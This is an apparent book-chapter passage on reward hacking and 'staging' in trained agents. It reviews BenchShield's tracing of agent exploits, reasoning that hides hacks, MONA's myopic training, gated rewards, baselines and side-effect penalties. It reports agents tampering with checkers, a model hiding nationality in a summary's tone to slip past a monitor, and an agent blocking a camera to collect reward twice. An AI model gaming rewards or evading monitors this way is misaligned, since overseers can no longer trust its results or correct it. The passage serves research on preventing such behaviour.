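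*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent effort to trace rewards in this way, concerns reward hacking in general, not staging. It draws on 456 records from more than 31,000 public runs in which language-model agents attempted coding and office tasks. Three annotators reviewed each record, and they found reward hacking in 314 of them (69 per cent), in 419 separate episodes. The percentage doesn't estimate how often agents cheat, because Zheng and colleagues selected the records and included some runs designed to elicit cheating.

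For each episode, the annotators looked for the first observable condition that the agent later exploited, and marked when it first tried the exploit and first succeeded. The first attempt typically came 60 per cent of the way through a run and the first success at 76 per cent, usually after legitimate work. Zheng and colleagues conclude that neither a scan of the initial state nor a check of the final answer would catch the exploit.

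Inspecting a task's initial state can reveal ways to exploit it, but not whether a particular agent used them. In one study, an automatic scan of the task files, made before any agent ran, found between 77 and 100 per cent of the complete exploit routes, depending on the benchmark. In one task, agents had to work out which customer records belonged together. One agent built its answer from the records it was given, while another copied the groupings from leaked answers. Both started with the same files and received the same reward, and nothing in the submitted answers showed how the agents had produced them.

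To tell such runs apart, BenchShield records what happens in the surrounding computer system, including which files the agent opens, what it submits and where the score comes from. When Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 cases, it reached a verdict on 126, and 96 per cent of those verdicts were correct. A language model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome was right 36 per cent of the time. BenchShield wrongly reported a violation in 3 of 50 honest runs on tasks with a loophole.

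The conditions that the annotators could classify were already present in the task files, such as a file that the agent should not have been able to change. The agents did not create these conditions, so the episodes aren't examples of staging. The same method would suit a study of staging if the annotators also recorded who or what created each condition. Conditions are hard to classify, however, and the annotators could not fit the enabling condition into any of their categories in 43 per cent of cases.

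A designer can make tracing easier in advance. Roth and colleagues planted their loopholes themselves, so a program could detect every use of one without anyone interpreting the agent's behaviour. A designer could do the same with precursors by planting faults in known places and listing them. This would narrow the search to repaired faults that were not on the list. Those would still need an explanation, since the agent might have caused them or they might be natural faults that nobody had noticed.

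Even a perfect record of what an agent did doesn't show why, so finding out still requires changing the reward or blocking the agent's influence on the event. Staging by omission is even harder to find because it may leave no entry in the record, as when a fire crew lets brush build up to have more fires.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to show directly why they acted. If a coding agent wrote that it would add a fault now to earn a reward for fixing it later, that would be better evidence of intention than any count of faults. Investigators can also use the reasoning to find the part of a long record that deserves attention.

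A model's reasoning is much less useful as evidence that nothing is wrong. Hu and colleagues examined the reasoning that accompanied confirmed hacks by four open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether the reasoning disclosed the exploit, left it out or presented it as legitimate, and people checked a sample of these judgements. The reasoning left out or disguised the exploit in about 30 per cent of hacks by the two Qwen models and nearly 100 per cent of those by Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Training had not rewarded any of the models for concealment. An investigator who relied on the reasoning of the Llama and Gemma models would have missed almost every hack, though larger models may behave differently.

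Staging could be even less visible in a model's reasoning than these hacks were. A model has to write specific code to exploit a checker, but a model that had learned to stage errors without foresight might have no plan that could appear in its reasoning.

A model's reasoning can also suggest cheating when the result was legitimate, because the model may consider a shortcut and reject it, or try one that has no effect on its score. Zheng and colleagues describe a run in which the agent abandoned one attempt at tampering and earned its reward by a different exploit. Anyone who read only about the first attempt would have been right that the agent cheated but wrong about how. A suspicious passage is therefore best used as a lead to check against the record of what the agent did and which actions earned its reward.

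## Designing rewards that staging cannot exploit

A designer who catches a robot tipping over cups still has to change its reward. In the two-state office, the robot earns 5 for each cleaning and loses only 1 for each spill, so it gains by making spills and cleaning them up. A remedy has to remove that gain while still giving the robot a reason to clean up after visitors. Several remedies do this, but each has a drawback, and most leave the robot some other way to earn reward without doing its job.

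### Rewarding the clean floor

Russell and Norvig proposed rewarding the robot for a clean floor instead of for cleaning. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step on which the floor is clean and nothing for mopping. If it waits for visitors to make messes and mops them up immediately, the floor is clean for ten steps out of eleven, and the robot averages 0.91 per step. If it spills whenever the floor is clean, the floor is clean only half the time, and the effort of spilling reduces the average to zero.

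This requires constant inspection, and it also makes the reward a poorer guide to how well the robot works. A robot that mops up every mess immediately averages a reward of 0.99 per step in an office where visitors seldom spill anything (p = 0.01), but 0.67 in one where they spill things often (p = 0.5). The designer can't compare robots from different offices without correcting for how often visitors spill things.

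The robot also gains by locking visitors out. The floor then stays clean on every step, which raises the robot's return from 91 to 100 at γ = 0.99, so it would accept a penalty of almost 9 points to lock the door. The designer wanted a clean office that people could use, but rewarded only the cleanliness. To prevent this, the rewarded state has to include the office being open and whatever else the robot might sacrifice for a clean floor.

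### Charging for every mess

A designer who wants to keep the reward of 5 for each cleaning can instead subtract points whenever a mess appears, regardless of who made it, so there is no need to determine the cause. The robot still has the same incentive to mop, because it has already lost those points by the time it decides whether to clean.

Let the charge be m, and let γ be 0.9 as before. A spill followed by a cleaning is now worth −1 − m + 4.5 to the robot, which stays positive until m reaches 3.5. But the robot stops spilling at a charge of about 3.3, because it then does better to wait for a visitor's mess, which brings the same charge and reward without the effort of spilling.

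If the charge m exceeds 4.5, the robot loses more when a visitor's mess is recorded than it gains by mopping it up. It then has a reason to hide the mess, for example by sliding a rug over the spill before the camera registers it. A charge between 3.3 and 4.5 gives the robot no reason to make messes or to hide them.

The width of that safe range is c(1 + γp)/(1 − p), where c is the effort of spilling, so here it is 1.2c. Tipping over a cup takes very little effort. As c approaches zero, the lower limit rises to meet the upper one, and any charge large enough to stop the spills also makes hiding visitors' messes worthwhile, unless hiding them takes effort. The designer should also reward the robot only for cleaning messes it has already been charged for. Otherwise it could hide a mess from the camera, avoid the charge and collect the full reward of 5 for mopping it up later.

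Nobody seems to have tested this with a penalty on precursors. The nearest evidence is a loan task in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarise an invented loan application and then to accept or reject it from the summary alone. A second copy of the model monitored the summary and subtracted up to 1 point if it referred to the applicant's nationality. The decision earned 1 point if it matched the label in the data and lost 1 if it didn't. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the label every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

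Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the monitor's penalties fell below 0.002 points, yet the model scored above 0.4. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's performance dropped sharply, so its decisions still depended on nationality. The model had stopped mentioning nationality and was conveying it through tone. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the summary for the English applicant was noticeably gloomier than the one for the Welsh applicant.

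This shows that penalizing a model for what a monitor detects can train it to get the same thing past the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. The result doesn't show that a cleaning robot would hide messes, because a reference to nationality is not a precursor to a rewarded event.

### Baselines that the agent cannot move

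Many rewards depend on improvement over a baseline. If the designer weighs the dirt on the floor each morning and evening and rewards the robot for the difference, the robot can raise the baseline by dumping dirt before the morning weighing. It can't do this if the baseline is the average from the month before it arrived. If that average is 40 grams, the robot's reward is 40 minus the grams left in the evening, so bringing in dirt and removing it doesn't change the reward.

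A fixed baseline goes out of date, however. If the office doubles its staff, the robot loses reward for dirt it didn't cause. Updating the baseline corrects this but can bring back the incentive to stage. Suppose the designer resets the baseline each January to that month's average. An extra gram of dirt in January loses the robot 1 point that month but earns it 1 more point in every later month until the next reset. Some of the plants that destroyed HFC-23 similarly raised production in the years that set their baselines.

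Updating the baseline more often can remove the incentive to stage improvements, provided that the robot also loses points when things get worse. If the baseline is always last month's level, the robot loses 1 point for an extra gram this month and earns 1 point back next month, when the point is worth slightly less because of discounting. But if the designer rewards improvement and ignores decline, the robot can alternate between dirty and clean months and collect a reward for each clean one.

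The same idea applies to language models that correct themselves. SCoRe gives a model a bonus for improving on its own first attempt, but uses a discount factor of zero, which removes the incentive to spoil that attempt. A designer who wanted to give credit across both attempts could have a frozen copy of the model write the first one. The model being trained could then gain nothing by making mistakes in the first attempt, because it would not write it. But it would be practising on the frozen copy's errors, which may come to differ from its own.

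A baseline that the agent can't influence can be hard to find. Utility indifference had this problem because the agent could affect the value that the formula used to calculate the agent's compensation.

Another option is to reward only cases that someone else has opened. A town could pay its fire crew only for fires that a warden reports, and pay the warden a flat salary. This stops false reports by the crew, but the crew can still light a fire and wait for the warden to see it. The warden therefore also has to establish how each fire started.

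This is easier in software. The rule that helped the company test its coding agent for staging, rewarding repairs only to faults that were already in the code, can also serve as the permanent reward. But an agent that works on the same program week after week could leave a fault in one task and repair it in the next. The rule also gives the agent no reason to repair other faults, including ones it caused by accident. And an agent that can't tell which faults qualify may keep planting them for a while, like the robot that couldn't tell its own messes from visitors'.

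### Bonuses only for correct results

Designers who add bonuses for useful intermediate steps can withhold them unless the final result is correct. This is a *gated reward*. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used one to train a language model that compares two long answers and picks the better one, looking up facts with search tools as it goes. Their reward is

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool

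R_EM is 1 if the model gives the right verdict and 0 otherwise, R_tool is the score for its choice of tools, and λ is 0.5. The sign function is 1 when the verdict is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the model gets no reward for a wrong verdict, however good its searches were. It gets 1.5 for a right verdict after well-chosen searches.

Hu, Shi and colleagues tested the effect of removing each part. Without any reward for using tools, the model searched too little and its accuracy dropped. Without the gate, it searched far too much, both during and after training. They suggest this was because it earned substantial reward for searching even when its verdict was wrong. The paper doesn't report how many searches the model made, so the size of the effect is unclear. Doubling λ with the gate in place made no significant difference.

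Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar failure in more detail. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching, and its reward was the sum of five terms. One was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer's words matched the reference answer. The others rewarded answers that drew on the retrieved text and penalised excessive searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The run later collapsed. Verma suspected the length limit was cutting answers off, but doubling it didn't prevent another collapse.

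Verma then multiplied the four behavioural terms by a gate that opens gradually as the answer improves:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (behavioural terms)

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. In Verma's comparison, a run without the gate kept running but did worse than the gated one. This result is plausible but rough, because some of Verma's evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset, and two larger evaluations of the same model gave conflicting averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, which the book does not reconcile.

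Gating has two further drawbacks. Verma warns that if the model hardly ever answers correctly, the gate is almost always shut and the model learns nothing from the bonuses. The formula also gates the penalties, so a completely wrong answer receives no penalty for excessive searching. If the behavioural terms for a perfect answer totalled less than about −1.4, the model would get a higher reward by being wrong.

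A gate checks only the final result, which is its more serious limitation against staging. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and a bonus of 0.5 for each error it appears to correct along the way.

| What the model does | Reward without a gate | Reward with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly at once | 1 | 1 |
| Makes one rewarded correction but ends on a wrong answer | 0.5 | 0 |
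| Makes an error on purpose, corrects it and ends on the right answer | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The gate removes the bonus for corrections that don't lead to a right final answer. It doesn't stop the model from staging an error and then repairing it, because the final answer is right and the model still gets the bonus. The gate may even make staging harder to notice, since the model now gains only from errors it can fix, and those don't lower its final accuracy. To prevent this kind of staging too, the designer would have to make the bonus depend on where the error came from.

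### Myopic training with an overseer's approval

Staging takes at least two steps: one to create the precursor and another to collect the reward. Farquhar and colleagues define *multi-step reward hacking* in much the same way, as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are jointly necessary for the return but insufficient alone. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), cuts the connection between the steps. Training gives an action no credit for anything that happens later. Instead, an overseer judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task and adds that judgement to the action's immediate reward:

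r_MONA = r^I + r^A

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval. SCoRe also sets the discount to zero, but it has no r^A. Suppose the cleaning robot's mop is in a cupboard, and fetching it has a small penalty and no reward. Under purely myopic training, without r^A, the robot would never learn to fetch it. An overseer who understands cleaning can approve of the trip to the cupboard and disapprove of tipping over a cup. The robot then learns to fetch the mop, and it has no incentive to spill, because training doesn't credit the spill with the 5 points for mopping.

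The method's main advantage is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise the scheme. If nobody could see why the robot moved a cup to the edge of a desk, the overseer would have no reason to approve the move, and a later reward for cleaning couldn't make up for the missing approval.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the agent's incentives with the influence diagrams that Everitt and colleagues used. Under ordinary training, an agent choosing an action has an instrumental control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has that incentive only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. Because the approval is included, the agent can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

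The researchers tested MONA in three environments. In the first two, they used the same rewards for both kinds of training, so that the two differed only in how they passed credit back.

**Test-driven development** is the closest to staging. Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, then wrote a program and earned reward for the share of those tests the program passed. Another language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, for example because they all had the same answer, and then to write a program that did little more than pass them.

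Across ten training runs of each kind, models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but their programs did better on thorough, unseen tests. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to improve much. They suspect that this prompt affected how the model explored, so the setting is somewhat artificial.

In the loan task, MONA scored about 0.4, the most a model can earn without using nationality. Changing the applicants' nationalities did not affect its performance. The reward for the summary did not depend on the decision that followed, so the model gained nothing by including nationality in the summary.

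**Camera Dropbox** is a small grid with an agent, two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole, and the run ends when it detects a box going in, so the agent should earn the reward only once. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. This is closer to tampering than to staging because it interferes with a sensor, but here too an early step that earns nothing makes a later reward possible. The approval came from a policy that does the task properly.

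*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the best-known figures for this environment, taken from data that the original researchers released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and collected twice in 91.5 per cent of cases, and the MONA agent in 0.0 per cent. The MONA agent did what its designers wanted 99.9 per cent of the time, and the ordinary agent 7.7 per cent. The 91.5 per cent measures how often the ordinary agent cheated, not how likely ordinary training is to produce an agent that cheats. When Farquhar and colleagues ran ordinary training of this kind three times, one of the three agents never learned the trick.

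When MONA training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the habit about as fast as a new agent learned the task. MONA can therefore remove this behavior as well as keep agents from discovering it.

### How far ahead training may look

A designer can choose a compromise between MONA and ordinary training by giving each action credit for rewards over the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made the agent better at the task when the approval was noisy, but the agent cheated again once the horizon was long enough. In versions where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent started cheating only at longer horizons.

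This makes simple kinds of staging hard to prevent. The cleaning robot mops one step after it spills, so even one extra step of credit restores its incentive to spill.

The size of a step matters for the same reason. MONA does not prevent a hack that fits inside a single step, such as a program that checks for the expected test cases and prints their answers. If training scores a language model's response as a whole, an error and its correction within that response belong to the same step, so MONA would not remove the incentive to stage the error. The designer would have to split the response and score its parts separately.

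MONA also removes an incentive without guaranteeing good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a short-sighted agent could set up a hack by accident if the first step earned reward for other reasons. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, copying the highest-scoring learners brought back behaviour that a zero discount should have ruled out.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA depends on the overseer judging plans before seeing how they turn out. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens without this condition in the loan task, by having a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and using the resulting score as the approval. The trained model soon learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone again, because the frozen copy responded to it. Training no longer rewarded the model for influencing its own later decision, but it did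 reward the model for influencing the frozen copy's decision.

They describe a range of ways to produce the approval. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help her if she had to finish the task herself. This is very restrictive, so they generally favour having her predict how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what it does next. She could delegate the prediction to a research team or a betting market, but traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, expect a high score and bid up the summary's approval without telling anyone why. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real world and bases the approval on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

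Approval can also depend on outcomes in less obvious ways. Suppose a designer trains a model on records of the two-state office to predict how much reward follows each action, and uses its predictions as the approval. The model would predict 18.4 for spilling and 16.9 for waiting, the same values Q-learning learned, so a robot trained on that approval would spill.

According to one of the paper's theorems, MONA finds the best policy under the original reward if the approval matches the future return under that policy. When the original reward is 5 for each cleaning, the best policy is to spill. To prevent this, the approval has to reflect what the overseer wants, not just predict the reward accurately.

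Another theorem shows that, if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each state, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, so it can do better than an imitator. MONA's main drawback is that it limits capability, because the agent won't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players at first took it for a blunder. An overseer would probably have marked it down, and MONA would have trained the program not to play it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They preferred closer monitoring, because people could still detect and patch most reward hacking.

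Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one made from two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did what the designer wanted only 11.9 per cent of the time.

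Heath warns against concluding from this that the agent is safe but less capable, since an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The pilot runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations ran only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or a cheating one.

### Penalties for side effects

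A spill is also a side effect. Victoria Krakovna, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), defines a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. Her standard example is an agent breaking a vase in its path as it crosses a room. A designer can't list every possible side effect in advance, so researchers have tried adding a general penalty for changing the world. The penalty measures how much the world differs from some baseline, and a badly chosen baseline creates new incentives.

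*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Krakovna and her colleagues, calls one of these incentives *offsetting*. In the test for it, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break. The agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. Suppose the penalty's baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. The vase is broken in that world, so rescuing it counts as a deviation. According to the Future of Life Institute, an agent with this kind of penalty rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

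With a reward of 1 for the rescue and a penalty of 0.5 for ending up away from the baseline, the agent earns 0.5 if it rescues the vase and leaves it safe, but 1 if it rescues the vase and then puts it back in danger. Without the penalty, it would have no reason to undo the rescue. If every rescue earned the reward, putting the vase back would also set up another rescue.

A *stepwise inaction baseline* fixes this by starting the comparison afresh at every step. It compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safely on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there. Putting it back on the belt is therefore a new deviation with its own penalty:

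| What the agent does | Penalty against inaction from the start | Stepwise penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase and leaves it safe | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

Changing which effects the penalty covers can also help. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that an agent saved a vase and then undid the rescue when the penalty covered any change in what it could still bring about. The agent did not undo the rescue when the penalty covered only losses, because saving the vase added to its options and so incurred no penalty.

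The stepwise baseline also works for the cleaning robot. Suppose the designer subtracts 3 points whenever the robot's action leaves the floor dirtier than inaction would have. At γ = 0.9, spilling is then worth 2.6 and waiting 4.1, so the robot waits. Visitors' spills would have happened anyway, so the robot loses no points for them and has no reason to hide them or lock people out. A penalty for every mess removes the incentives to spill, hide messes and lock people out only if its size falls within a safe range, which shrinks to nothing as spilling gets easier.

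It is hard to know what inaction would have led to. Krakovna and her colleagues computed this with a simulator of their small test worlds, but nobody has a simulator of an office full of people. People can also disagree about what counts as inaction. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) distinguishes an agent that does nothing from an agent that its owners never deployed, because an agent's presence can change what happens. For example, visitors may be more careless with their coffee when a cleaning robot is standing by. A self-driving car at speed may crash if it does nothing, so a penalty based on inaction would not count a crash against the car.

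The stepwise baseline also ignores delayed effects and gives the agent no incentive to undo them once they are under way, as Flo explains in a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*. For example, the robot could move a cup to the edge of a desk, where a visitor knocks it off an hour later. The floor is still clean when the robot moves the cup, and by the time the cup falls, it would have fallen whether or not the robot did anything at that moment. The designer can catch this by simulating what follows with and without the move, but that requires an even better simulator.

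The measure of deviation matters as much as the baseline. Krakovna and her colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. It works for damage like a broken vase, which nobody can restore. But an agent can easily mop up a spill, so the penalty for spilling is close to zero. Staged events are usually reversible, because the agent has to reverse them to earn its reward. To discourage them, a designer has to measure the mess directly, which means knowing in advance which precursors to look for.

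A penalty that uses inaction as its baseline cannot deter an agent from staging events by omission. A fire crew that lets a small fire grow to earn a higher fee incurs no penalty, because doing nothing is the baseline. The town would do better to pay the same fee for small fires as for large ones.
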